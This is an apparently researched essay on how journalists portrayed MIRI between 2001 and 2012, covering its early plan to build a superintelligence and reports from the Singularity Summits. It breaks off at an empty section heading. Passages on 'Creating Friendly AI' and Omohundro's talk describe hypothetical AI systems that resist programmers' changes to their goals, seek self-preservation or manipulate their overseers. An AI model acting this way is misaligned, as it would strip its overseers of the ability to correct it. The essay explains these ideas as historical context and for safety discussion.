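# How the press has portrayed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2001 to 2026

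## What the institute is and how its work changed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff argue that artificial intelligence smarter than people would probably kill everyone if anybody built it with today's methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Since its founding, its people have planned to build a superintelligent machine themselves, run a yearly conference, worked on mathematics and, since 2023, campaigned for governments to stop anyone from building such a machine.

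### The terms and the argument

The *singularity* is a supposed future point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. The idea is older than the institute. I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve itself would then find further improvements, and so leave human intelligence far behind, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil called it the "singularity".

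A *superintelligence* is an AI much more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. *Friendly AI* was Yudkowsky's early name for a superintelligence designed to want what is good for people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discussed a sceptic's example of an unfriendly one, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky was hopeful then, reasoning that everyone who hears the example can tell the AI is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might need no compromises in its design. *Alignment*, the term that later replaced "Friendly AI", is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

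*The Problem* (2024) sets out MIRI's core argument in five steps. First, AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, for example, went from knowing nothing about Go to playing it better than any person in three days. Second, a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals. Third, those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. Fourth, building something that powerful with the wrong goals would be lethal. Fifth, governments can still avert this if they act aggressively enough.

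The conclusion applies only if researchers have "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". It is not an argument against superintelligence as such. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. The argument also does not specify a date. In the same post, Bourgon reported an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers. The median forecast was that human-level general AI was nine years away, and one researcher forecast 52 years.

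### A superintelligence by 2010

The institute's founders wanted to speed up the development of artificial intelligence. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology with references, dates the founding to 27 July 2000, when co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty. The institute was first based in the Atlanta area, where Yudkowsky had recently moved from Chicago (Yudkowsky 2000).

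He had proposed such an institute that January. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI and said he would prefer 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted an AI in place before that could happen. He also wanted supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI development, and to evade the regulations if they passed. After July 2000 he kept the goal but added a note that much of the plan was obsolete, since a small private team now looked able to do what he had wanted a whole open-source industry for.

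That September, Natasha Vita-More asked on a mailing list, under the heading *Simplify! A modest proposal*, whether the institute aimed to produce research or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky (2000) replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000), who signed as the institute's director, quoted this a few hours later and added only that somebody else was handling "the other stuff", such as spreading the idea and eventually holding conferences.

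Bourgon now says the founders based the plan on the assumption that greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the best-known book on superintelligence, had already disputed this in December 1998, before the institute existed. Yudkowsky (1998) argued that people can rely on post-singularity beings to recognize what is really moral and be bound by it. Bostrom replied that he was not at all certain that superintelligence implied morality.

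Some later accounts of the founding are much milder. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded the institute, says the original mission was to "help humanity prepare" for the arrival of machine intelligence, which does not seem to fit the posts of 2000.

### The turn to caution

Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually, over about two years. By June 2001 he had published *Creating Friendly AI*, which was nearly book-length, and according to Timelines the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 give its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But at first, as he later explained in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he still expected any superintelligence to turn out well, and added Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He reasoned that a clever enough mind would discover any real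 moral facts, so people would have to give it good goals only if there were none. He still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. This was roughly where things stood when Wired News profiled the group in April 2001.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a September 2008 essay, Yudkowsky describes realizing in late 2002 that his 1997 AI proposals, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, would have killed him and everyone else. He had accounted for risks on paper without believing that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He then decided to stop and say that he did not yet know how to do this, which he thought lowered his standing among AI researchers, who respected people with code.

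The date comes from his own memory six years later, but other evidence fits it. Bourgon puts the institute's shift at "around 2003", and in December 2004 Yudkowsky (2004) was already writing on a mailing list that he had been "so mistaken earlier in my life" in thinking superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent.

Out of caution, Yudkowsky now wanted the theory of a safe design before anybody wrote the program, but the institute did not give up the idea of writing it. Timelines quotes the mission on the institute's tax forms for 2013 to 2015, which ends with the aim to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals", if necessary. A reporter could therefore accurately describe the institute in those years as people hoping to build a safe superintelligence.

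### From Atlanta to a bestseller campaign

On 2 February 2005 the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. It founded the Singularity Summit conference with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and held the first one at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* describes a two-day event with about 25 speakers a year and an audience that regularly passed 800. The summit took place in New York in 2009 and 2011.

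Yudkowsky was meanwhile writing long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning, and the loose community that formed around it became known as the rationalists. According to Timelines, the institute called LessWrong a key venue for recruitment in its account of its work in 2009, and many participants in its visiting fellows programme had first heard of the institute there.

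The institute then gave up most of this work. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) also attributed its choice of a bland name to market research, in which researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The training in reasoning went to a sister group, the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described the overall change as a move from "movement-building" to technical research.

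The research was mathematics, mostly on *agent foundations*, the study of how an ideal reasoning agent would make decisions, trust its own reasoning and change itself safely. In 2017 the institute added a line of work that involved more engineering, because it had grown more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come soon. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that this newer work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

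Yudkowsky made his own despair public over the next two years. In late 2021 he wrote that he saw no "way out through hard work alone". On April Fool's Day 2022 he published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The date and title have confused people ever since. The title was a joke and the institute had not adopted such a strategy, but his pessimism was sincere.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish's reply to Yudkowsky, reduced the post to three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work; that the right thing to do is to maximise the log odds of survival; and that the way to do that is to adopt the frame of mind Yudkowsky called dying with dignity. Odds compare the chance of survival with the chance of extinction, and on a logarithmic scale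 every doubling counts the same, so raising them from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 is worth as much as raising them from 1:2 to 1:1. On this measure, work can be well worth doing even though it will almost certainly fail. Ladish did not dispute the arithmetic, but he objected that the slogan was demotivating and depressing, and so would not help him, at least, to raise those odds.

The success of ChatGPT changed the institute's plans more than any of its own research results. During 2023, when Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for a worldwide halt, its leaders found the public and politicians more willing to listen than they had expected, and they gave policy and communications priority over research. That October, Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, wrote in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* that technical research was no longer the top priority. A month later, Bourgon (2023)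 still introduced MIRI to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum as a research nonprofit that studies "the technical challenges involved in making smarter-than-human AI systems safe".

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. MIRI, which began with a plan for getting round the regulators, now says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until somebody solves alignment.

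### The people whom journalists meet

Yudkowsky has been the public face throughout, yet he does not appear among the institute's chief executives since 2004. Timelines and MIRI's own announcements give this succession:

| Head | Title | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Tyler Emerson | Executive director | 2004 to early 2009 |
| Michael Vassar | President | February 2009 to 2012 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director | November 2011 to 2015 |
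| Nate Soares | Executive director | 2015 to 2023 |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief executive officer | From 2023 |

Yudkowsky signed as "Research Fellow" in 2000 and was later senior research fellow. In 2023 he became chair of the board, which MIRI said recognized the "de facto reality" that his views weigh heavily in its direction. Reporters who treat him as the leader are therefore roughly right about his influence, although he didn't have a leader's title for most of the period.

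Vassar was president during the Summit's busiest years and spoke at it. He left in 2012 to found MetaMed, which sold personalised medical advice. Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined. MIRI's *Our Team* describes him as the main author of most of the institute's agent foundations agenda. He gave up the top post in 2023 to become president. Bourgon arrived in 2012, soon after a master's degree in engineering at the University of Guelph. MIRI later made him chief operating officer and second-in-command (MIRI, 2016). He had run the institute's daily operations for years before he had the title.

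When MIRI announced the new posts, it said that the three current leaders disagreed about which technical research was most promising, and that the board therefore gave each of them a separate budget to fund it.

### Four kinds of coverage

Most press coverage of the institute consists of profiles, conference reports, interviews and reviews, and each form misleads in a different way. A profile is a reported article about a person or an organisation. Its writer chooses the scene, the quotations and which critics to call, so the portrayal depends heavily on who is left out. A conference report also covers speakers from outside the institute. Only a handful of the 25 speakers at one Summit were the institute's own, and a reader could easily attribute Kurzweil's views to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky gave a talk at the 2007 Summit to distinguish three schools of thought that all used the word "singularity".

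In an interview, the subject describes himself. John Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he tells people at parties in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, for Scientific American. Yudkowsky said that, depending on the venue, he called himself a decision theorist or a cofounder of MIRI, or talked about his fiction. The journalist shapes an interview through the questions, and there is usually nobody else in the piece to disagree. A reviewer tests a written argument and may never have met anyone from the institute. There were few reviews until the 2025 book.

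## The first profile: Wired News in April 2001

On 18 April 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians mailing list that a draft of his paper on Friendly AI was ready for comment. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope technology will help humans overcome their biological limits, and some of them had been arguing with him for more than a year. Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), that the draft had begun as a small section of another paper, taken eight months to write, and grown to 740 kilobytes, twice the length of the rest of that paper.

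The next day Wired News, an online technology news service, ran a profile of him by Declan McCullagh titled "Making HAL Your Pal". HAL is the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

McCullagh begins by writing that Yudkowsky "has devoted his young life to an undeniably unusual pursuit", and reports that he is 21, lives in Atlanta and skipped high school and college. He then covers the singularity and the origin of the word, the essay (750 KB by McCullagh's count), and the doubters. The article ends with a quotation from Yudkowsky to the effect that only he can save the world.

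McCullagh gives two outside opinions. One is from an AI researcher he does not name: "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Yudkowsky had tried to preempt the charge of speculation in *friendly ai now open for commentary*, his notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group. He wrote there that the paper moved the topic from "pure speculation" to "technical speculation". Because the researcher is anonymous, readers cannot tell what he works on or whether he had opened the paper. Unless McCullagh had sent him an advance copy, he had about a day to read a paper as long as a book.

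Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was not worried about whether AI would be friendly, because making a system even reasonably intelligent was so hard that friendliness would be easy by comparison. The institute partly agreed. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), its short introduction, which appeared on Ray Kurzweil's website two weeks later, describes making an AI Friendly as a small effort compared with making an AI at all. But the institute disagreed with Halevy about when to start. It thought some features had to go in early, and compared the problem to the Y2K bug, because four-digit years take almost no effort if a programmer thinks of them in advance and a great deal afterwards.

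The article portrays Yudkowsky as an activist who wants to hasten the singularity. McCullagh's description was accurate, although Yudkowsky later became known for wanting AI development stopped. In 2001 the institute still intended to build true AI itself, and believed that somebody could do so within ten years.

### "Too much about me"

Yudkowsky wrote to McCullagh that afternoon. McCullagh ran excerpts, with permission, on Politech, his mailing list about politics and technology, under the title *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

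He liked the title and thought the summary was great, but his worries began at the first sentence. He felt there was too much about him and "whether he was a nice person", and no explanation of what the singularity is or what the paper specifically proposes. His complaint was partly practical. He had no degree and did not want to rely on a high SAT score from the age of eleven, so he needed people to look at his current work and see that it was good. Somebody who knew cognitive science could have read the whole article without finding any of that work. He wrote that he would rather "turn grey and faceless" than let his life story get in the institute's way.

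He did not object to the unnamed researcher's verdict, but he wanted the article to include at least one technical idea as well, and suggested probabilistic supergoals. Failing that, he would have settled for one sentence explaining that Friendliness is what the AI wants, not something imposed on it. He partly blamed his own inexperience. He wrote that next time he would tell the reporter that any fool can design a system that works when nothing goes wrong, and that this was why the paper was 740K long.

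The demand for code made him angrier. He said the institute had never pretended to have any ("We plaster that fact all over the place") and was begging for money to start writing it. He could see why people might advise him to begin, but not why they got angry, since nobody would fund a group that hid in a basement until it had a complete AI to show.

In one passage that doesn't fit well with McCullagh's ending, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not necessarily doing this because he thought success was likely. He had picked the actions most likely to work, and he saw a good chance that the government would "mess up the Singularity" anyway. Someone who believes that only he can save the world, and that he may well fail, is a stranger subject than the one in the article. Still, Yudkowsky does not dispute the closing quotation in the published excerpts.

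The article still annoyed Yudkowsky in August. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel teased him on the list by quoting him as saying "I am your evolutionary superior, foolish mortal", a line Yudkowsky had given as an example of what not to say. "Who are you, Declan McCullagh?" Yudkowsky replied. In the April excerpts he doesn't accuse McCullagh of quoting him out of context, so either McCullagh had cut that part or Yudkowsky's grievance had grown over the summer.

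### The Extropians ask for code too

On the mailing list, Yudkowsky complained that the transhumanists had finally accepted he was "for real", and that he would now have to go through the same stage of incredulity with everybody else. Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list, disagreed. He answered that Yudkowsky was certainly a real person but his project was not, and sided with the anonymous researcher. "Nothing convinces better than a killer demo," he added.

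Leitl had made this criticism three weeks earlier, before the Wired profile appeared. In an exchange that Yudkowsky (2001) titled *Eugene turns strange*, Leitl told him to go to university and start doing things instead of talking about them. Yudkowsky replied that he already had the perfect job. In March 2000 the writer Damien Broderick, who said he loved Yudkowsky like a son, had remarked that all Yudkowsky had done so far was "talk a good game". Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed to have done more.

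Adrian Tymes sided with Leitl and also had a grievance. Many months before, he had offered to help build Flare, a programming language that the institute wanted for its AI. Yudkowsky had asked him to wait until the notes were ready, and Tymes, who was still waiting, wondered whether they existed. But he was not hostile, and he took the publicity more seriously than anyone else. He thought the article might bring in people who could build the system, and that how Yudkowsky handled the next few days could decide between a singularity with Friendly AI around 2005 to 2010 and one with unFriendly AI around 2030 or later. He put the chance of that at a few per cent at best.

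Yudkowsky replied that the institute had only one full-time person, who had other priorities, but that he could deliver when somebody had a use for the work. When Goertzel had asked him how to make a Friendly version of the AI that Goertzel's company, Webmind, was developing, Yudkowsky had written him a paper with diagrams in about a week. Then Webmind collapsed, and the institute lost its potential test case. Brian Atkins, the institute's director, added that coding would begin late that year, probably in Python, whether or not Flare existed by then. These two messages show the state of the project better than anything the anonymous researcher told McCullagh.

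Hardly any of this concerned the paper. Atkins suggested he might offer a free lunch in Atlanta for any comment that made it into the text. By 24 April, Matthew Gingell was arguing that Flare amounted to a macro preprocessor, a routine tool that rewrites a program's text before it runs, and Yudkowsky was pleading with Gingell to discuss something he had already had time to write up. Marie Tobias, who had been on the list for a week, praised Yudkowsky's vision and compassion but told him he would have to remake himself as a leader and learn to communicate.

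People who could easily open the full paper, and who knew the background far better than McCullagh did, also talked mostly about the young man and his lack of code. That makes it harder to blame the profile's focus on a reporter's taste for personalities, though it doesn't make the profile more informative.

### Could a news article have carried the idea?

A *supergoal* is a goal an AI pursues for its own sake, and a *subgoal* is one it pursues because it leads to a supergoal. In *Creating Friendly AI*, the version of the paper that he finished that June, Yudkowsky imagines programmers deciding to delete one of an AI's three supergoals. The AI predicts that its later self will pursue all three if it stops the programmers, but only two if it doesn't. It judges both futures by its current goals, so it prefers the first and resists the change. An AI that treats its goals as correct by definition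 would do this even without malice or a survival instinct.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as guesses. Its real goal is whatever the word "Friendliness" refers to, and its current description of that goal is an estimate, which can be wrong just as a belief about the colour of the sky can be. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly (0.9 × 0.9). The AI has reason to improve those odds by finding out where its description is mistaken. The programmers probably know, so their corrections help the AI pursue its real goal, and blocking them would work against that goal.

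He also worked out how much weight an AI should give one remark from a programmer. In his example, the AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly, and programmers object to one in 10,000 Friendly actions and nine in ten unFriendly ones. Out of 100,000 such cases, 90,000 would be Friendly and draw 9 objections, while 10,000 would be unFriendly and draw 9,000. An AI that hears an objection should therefore become 99.9% sure that the action is unFriendly.

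No news editor would print that calculation, but the basic idea can be explained without it. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI in a car factory. If its absolute, final goal is to paint cars green, it will resist when the factory switches to red, because it can predict that its future self would stop painting cars green. If it holds its goals as probably right instead of certainly right, it can accept the change. Yudkowsky was right on the narrow point, because a profile with room for the history of the word "singularity" had room for this two-sentence explanation.

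It is less clear that two sentences about green cars would have helped him much. They make the problem sound solved, and Yudkowsky himself warned that probabilistic supergoals "are not safe" without the rest of the design. An AI with nothing else may end up treating whatever signal adjusts the probabilities as its real goal. He illustrated this kind of failure with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI offers to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. He patches it, and it decides that its true goal must be his satisfaction with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain until he is satisfied. A fair summary would have needed another sentence to say that the idea does not work by itself, and probably one more on what else the design required, such as the paper's "shaper/anchor semantics".

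McCullagh would also have had to find the idea in the draft. The table of contents Yudkowsky posted with it has more than a hundred entries, but none for "probabilistic supergoals". Yudkowsky's remark about inexperience suggests that he hadn't pointed McCullagh to the idea either.

It was also hard to paraphrase Yudkowsky to his satisfaction. In July Anders Sandberg, a fellow transhumanist who knew the subject, used the phrase "pre-programmed friendliness" on the list. Yudkowsky objected that a Friendly AI is supposed to learn how people correct their goals, not just receive the goals somebody had on one particular day. When Sandberg asked what he should have written, Yudkowsky suggested "Friendly AI" or, for technical purposes, "CFAI-architecture Friendly AI", neither of which would have helped a Wired reader. Even if McCullagh had included the two sentences, Yudkowsky might well have objected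 to them.

Yudkowsky did eventually get the kind of reader he was hoping for. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) disputed the institute's actual proposals, starting with its view that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable. He thought safe AI depended on the political process and that the institute had failed to see this.

In April 2001 the unnamed researcher, Leitl and Yudkowsky all assumed that the project needed running code, and disagreed only about whether Yudkowsky would ever produce any. Late in 2002 he changed his mind and wanted the theory first. He later asked readers of his personal website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. This includes the paper, the letter to McCullagh and the line about saving the world.

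## Reports from the Singularity Summits and a New York cover story, 2006 to 2012

In 2001 Yudkowsky complained that Wired News had written too much about him. From 2006 reporters could write instead about the Singularity Summit, a weekend event where well-known scientists, inventors and investors spoke. The Summit was the institute's public face until 2012. Journalists often introduced the institute in half a sentence, as the host, and by 2010 one had written about the Summit at great length without mentioning Yudkowsky.

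### Two articles on the 2007 Summit

The first Summit, at Stanford in 2006, was free and drew 1,300 people. The institute held the second at the Palace of Fine Arts Theatre in San Francisco in September 2007 and charged $50 for two days. Abate (2007) reported these details in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, a preview for the San Francisco Chronicle.

Peter Thiel, the event's main backer, and Tyler Emerson, the executive director, speak for the institute in the preview. Abate calls the institute an "AI ethics outfit" and says that Thiel and his allies want the public to notice where technology is heading. Emerson mostly lists AI that already worked, such as search engines, the chess computer Deep Blue and a Volkswagen that had driven itself across the Mojave Desert. That was a sensible way to persuade newspaper readers that AI was not a dead field, but the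 institute's own work had little to do with these systems. Yudkowsky, who had no degree in mathematics or any other subject, appears briefly as a "South Bay mathematician" whom Thiel had met at dinner. The experts Abate names include Rodney Brooks of MIT, whose company made robot vacuum cleaners, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research.

Yudkowsky has a much larger part in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report for the libertarian magazine Reason. Bailey says the institute's chief goal is to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI will be friendly to humans. Yudkowsky then explains the three schools of thought that shared the word "singularity". Vernor Vinge's school holds that nobody can foresee what happens once something smarter than people exists. Kurzweil's expects steady exponential progress in computing, which people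 will use to turn themselves into superintelligences. I. J. Good's expects an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky adds that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

Bailey also reported the speakers' arguments. Norvig doubted that progress was accelerating in general, since world economic output and life expectancy had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century. Kurzweil replied that he meant information technology, and that output figures don't reflect how much better the products have become. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would be driven towards efficiency, self-preservation, creativity and acquiring resources. Bailey concluded that if Omohundro was right, there were good reasons to doubt that such a machine would be friendly to people. This is close to the institute's own case, and Bailey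 does not mention that Omohundro sat on its advisory board. Another speaker, Peter Voss, wrongly predicted that AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five.

Bailey ends the article by supporting the institute. He considered a proposal to let only governments own dangerous AIs, but rejected it because he regarded governments as "superhuman psychopaths". He also doubted that anyone could stop ill-meaning people from building AIs in secret. He concluded that everyone should hope for and support the institute's efforts to create friendly AI first. This was a fair description of the institute's aims at the time, and a libertarian readership would readily accept his premises. MIRI now asks governments to control dangerous AI, a role Bailey did not trust them with.

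Attendance figures for that weekend differ. Abate expected more than 700 people, and Bailey put the number at "600 or so". *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007) reports about 1,000 people and over 40 media outlets. Emerson had told Abate that the theatre seated 962 and that the organisers would be thrilled to sell out, so Omohundro's figure would mean a full house with some people standing. He may have counted everyone who came on either day, while Bailey perhaps estimated the crowd by eye. Omohundro also had more reason to round up. Even his figure is lower than the attendance at the free event the year before.

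Omohundro, whose talk had been about self-improving AI, called Bailey's piece thoughtful. He was amused by another piece, on the technology site ZDNet, which described him as a brave man in an expensive leather jacket who wanted to design a perfect humanoid robot.

### Forbes and Maisonneuve in New York

By October 2009 the Summit had moved to New York and a weekend ticket cost $498. Myers (2009) covered it for Forbes in *Machine Intelligence* and called Kurzweil the Singularity's "main man". Michael Vassar, by then the institute's president, appears in one line, saying that people after the singularity will be as powerless as jellyfish are today. The article mentions that the institute put on the event and had received money from Thiel. The only hint that the institute hoped to do anything about that powerlessness is a closing remark that the speakers promise to keep working to guarantee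 our survival.

Forbes, a business magazine, focused on investment. Myers found two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they thought the singularity mattered to their long-term investments, and reported Thiel's view that the financial crisis was really a crisis of technology. The crowd's favourite talk was about self-driving cars. For a sceptical view, Myers went to Ariel Rabkin, a third-year doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended. Rabkin said that human-level AI was very hard, that nobody was close to it, and that no colleague had ever mentioned the singularity. His comments were decent evidence of what computer scientists discussed in 2009, but weak evidence about whether the institute was right, since its complaint was that they weren't discussing the subject.

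Myers's article does not mention Yudkowsky, although he was on stage. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, live-blogged the sessions and described a panel with Yudkowsky, Thiel and Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing. Vassar, the moderator, asked the panelists when they had realized they wanted to change the world. Yudkowsky answered that once he saw there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world."

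The next summer, the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve published a much longer account of the same Summit. *The Intelligent Universe* describes how Yudkowsky used to go to futurist meetings and politely attack Kurzweil from the audience, asking whether the singularity was good or bad and what people could do about it. According to the magazine, Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky wrote on his own mailing list that Kurzweil was using the word "singularity" to sell the idea that progress would go on just as it had for a century. Kurzweil then joined the institute, first as an adviser and later as a board member. According to the magazine, this was because Kurzweil needed a link to the activists and the institute needed his fame and connections.

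This is the best history of the partnership in the Summit coverage, though at the start it wrongly names Emerson, who arrived later, as Yudkowsky's co-founder in 2000.

*Maisonneuve* also explained the institute's worry with the example of a superintelligence that makes paperclips and takes people apart for their atoms without disliking them. It then questioned the proposed remedy, an AI with good values. People at the institute liked to say that such an AI would refuse to rewrite its values, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a killer. The writer, whom Vassar had just scolded for anthropomorphism, objected that nothing could be more anthropomorphic than an AI with Gandhi's values.

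Vassar's complaint was that nobody should expect a machine to have human motives by default. That is a claim about prediction, while the Gandhi example is about design, so a person can believe both. The Gandhi example makes the same point as Yudkowsky's 2001 case of the AI that resists losing a goal. The magazine's other objection, which was better, was that somebody has to choose the first values, and the writer did not trust a movement whose best-known figures were Kurzweil, who advised the Pentagon, and Thiel, a libertarian financier.

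Critics in the article made the same point. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, held a rival session in a bar seventy blocks away and said that software is political, so AI will be too. Giulio Prisco, who had flown in from Italy to show support, was tired of hearing that people like him were naive about politics. Ben Goertzel, whom the magazine identifies as a researcher at the institute, said he wouldn't hesitate to annihilate himself in favour of "some amazing superbeing". Yudkowsky had set out to prevent roughly that outcome for everyone else, but a reader could easily finish the article thinking the institute wanted it.

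### The Independent in 2010

The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* begins at the opening reception of the 2010 Summit, held in a San Francisco apartment that Thiel had lent for the evening. Vassar is the host and the only person in the article who speaks for the institute. He describes two futures to the reporter, one in which robots kill you and everyone you love and one in which you live forever, and adds that very clever people can make a strong case for either. The line is memorable, but neither it nor the rest of the article gives the institute's reason for existing, which was that the outcome depends on how somebody builds the machine.

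It has short profiles of eight thinkers, but not of Vassar or Yudkowsky. Its glossary defines transhumanism, extropy and the singularity, but not Friendly AI. The closest idea to Friendly AI comes from David Hanson, a roboticist who wanted to make robots lovable so that people would not pick a fight with them. The institute was worried about the machines' goals rather than people's feelings towards them.

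One of the eight is Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London and soon known as a founder of the AI company DeepMind. He told the reporter that he was interested in the singularity but was not a singularitarian, and found the idea "a bit Californian". He thought AI was so far from being dangerous or sentient that researchers needed to do a lot more work before they could properly analyse the dangers. But he expected amazing breakthroughs by 2020, and wanted to create a lab where computer scientists and neuroscientists would work together.

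The institute had argued since 2001 that safety work had to start early, so Hassabis was contradicting his hosts. The reporter instead contrasted him with Goertzel, who would not have been shocked by a singularity in 2015. This made a disagreement about when to study the danger look like one about when the singularity would arrive. Hassabis was right that nothing in 2010 was dangerous, and 2015 passed without a singularity. But MIRI's 2024 statement of its case uses a DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, as its example of how fast a machine can pass the human level.

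### "Rapture of the nerds"

Another of the Independent's eight, the environmentalist Stewart Brand, said that people had correctly called the singularity "the Rapture of the Nerds", after the moment when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. The joke was already old. In 2009 The New Atlantis had credited a version of it to the novelist Ken MacLeod, in a live-blog reply to a reader who had noticed the same resemblance. A supporter protested in Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* that the Rapture concerns God and the singularity rests on science. This objection misses the point, because the joke is about the audience's hopes. The joke fits Kurzweil's audience better than the institute, which thought that doing nothing would probably lead to death.

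The phrase "rapture of the nerds" appeared in a headline in October 2012, when the technology site The Verge reported on the institute's last Summit. Lifeboat Foundation's *Rapture of the nerds* (2012) reprints the opening, including the question of whether the singularity will "turn us into gods or end the human race". Tickets cost $795, nearly sixteen times the 2007 price. The first person on stage in the article is Julia Galef, president of the institute's sister group, the Center for Applied Rationality, in front of a giant picture of the dying android from *Blade Runner*. Norvig and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman also appear. The reporter's theme is that people whose careers depend on data kept drifting towards questions about the meaning of life.

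Later, the reporter wrote that most people had come out of curiosity, but that "fear was the emotion the Institute leveraged in trying to solicit support". The institute did ask for money by describing a disaster, but it also believed in the disaster, so fear was the substance of its argument as well as a way to raise funds. The reporter also wrote that they didn't come away thinking the institute was an apocalyptic cult. On LessWrong, one reader wondered how many people would remember the word "didn't" a week later. Another had noticed no factual errors, which seemed almost incredible by media standards, but a third replied that several quotations were invented or misattributed.

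Mic's *Human Immortality*, by the data scientist Hamdan Azhar, covers the same weekend and states the institute's aim more clearly than any of the other later reports. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, admitted that general AI would probably not suit humanity's goals, and said the institute existed to improve the odds by developing new mathematics. This takes up one paragraph, and most of the rest is about Kurzweil. In one exchange, a man in his sixties asks him, his voice faltering, "Do you think we'll make it?", and Kurzweil answers that he thinks they have a very good chance.

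Azhar noticed that if the singularity is a break in history, nobody can know that health and wealth will keep rising after it. When he put this to Kurzweil at the party afterwards, Kurzweil grinned and said that they would. Azhar had discovered for himself the difference between Vinge's school and Kurzweil's, which Yudkowsky had explained on stage five years earlier.

### Kurzweil and the missing founder

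MIRI's list of talks includes Kurzweil at all seven Summits and Yudkowsky at every one except 2008 and 2012, so it was fair for Azhar to leave Yudkowsky out. In 2009 and 2010 Yudkowsky gave a talk and sat on a panel, and the 2010 panel included Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind.

| Summit | Report | Who speaks for the institute | Yudkowsky on the programme | Yudkowsky in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
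| 2007 | Abate | Thiel, Emerson | Yes | Briefly |
| 2007 | Bailey | Yudkowsky | Yes | At length |
| 2009 | Myers | Vassar | Yes | No |
| 2009 | Maisonneuve | Vassar, Goertzel | Yes | At length |
| 2010 | The Independent | Vassar | Yes | No |
| 2012 | Mic | Muehlhauser | No | No |

Reporters understandably wrote about Kurzweil, who was cheerful and had bestselling books, famous inventions and a date for the singularity. But readers came away with his message that things would turn out well, while the conference's organisers believed they might easily turn out badly. Even Horgan, a science journalist who debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit, took Yudkowsky for Kurzweil's disciple when he interviewed him on video that year, and later admitted that this was why the interview had gone badly.

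### The university with a similar name

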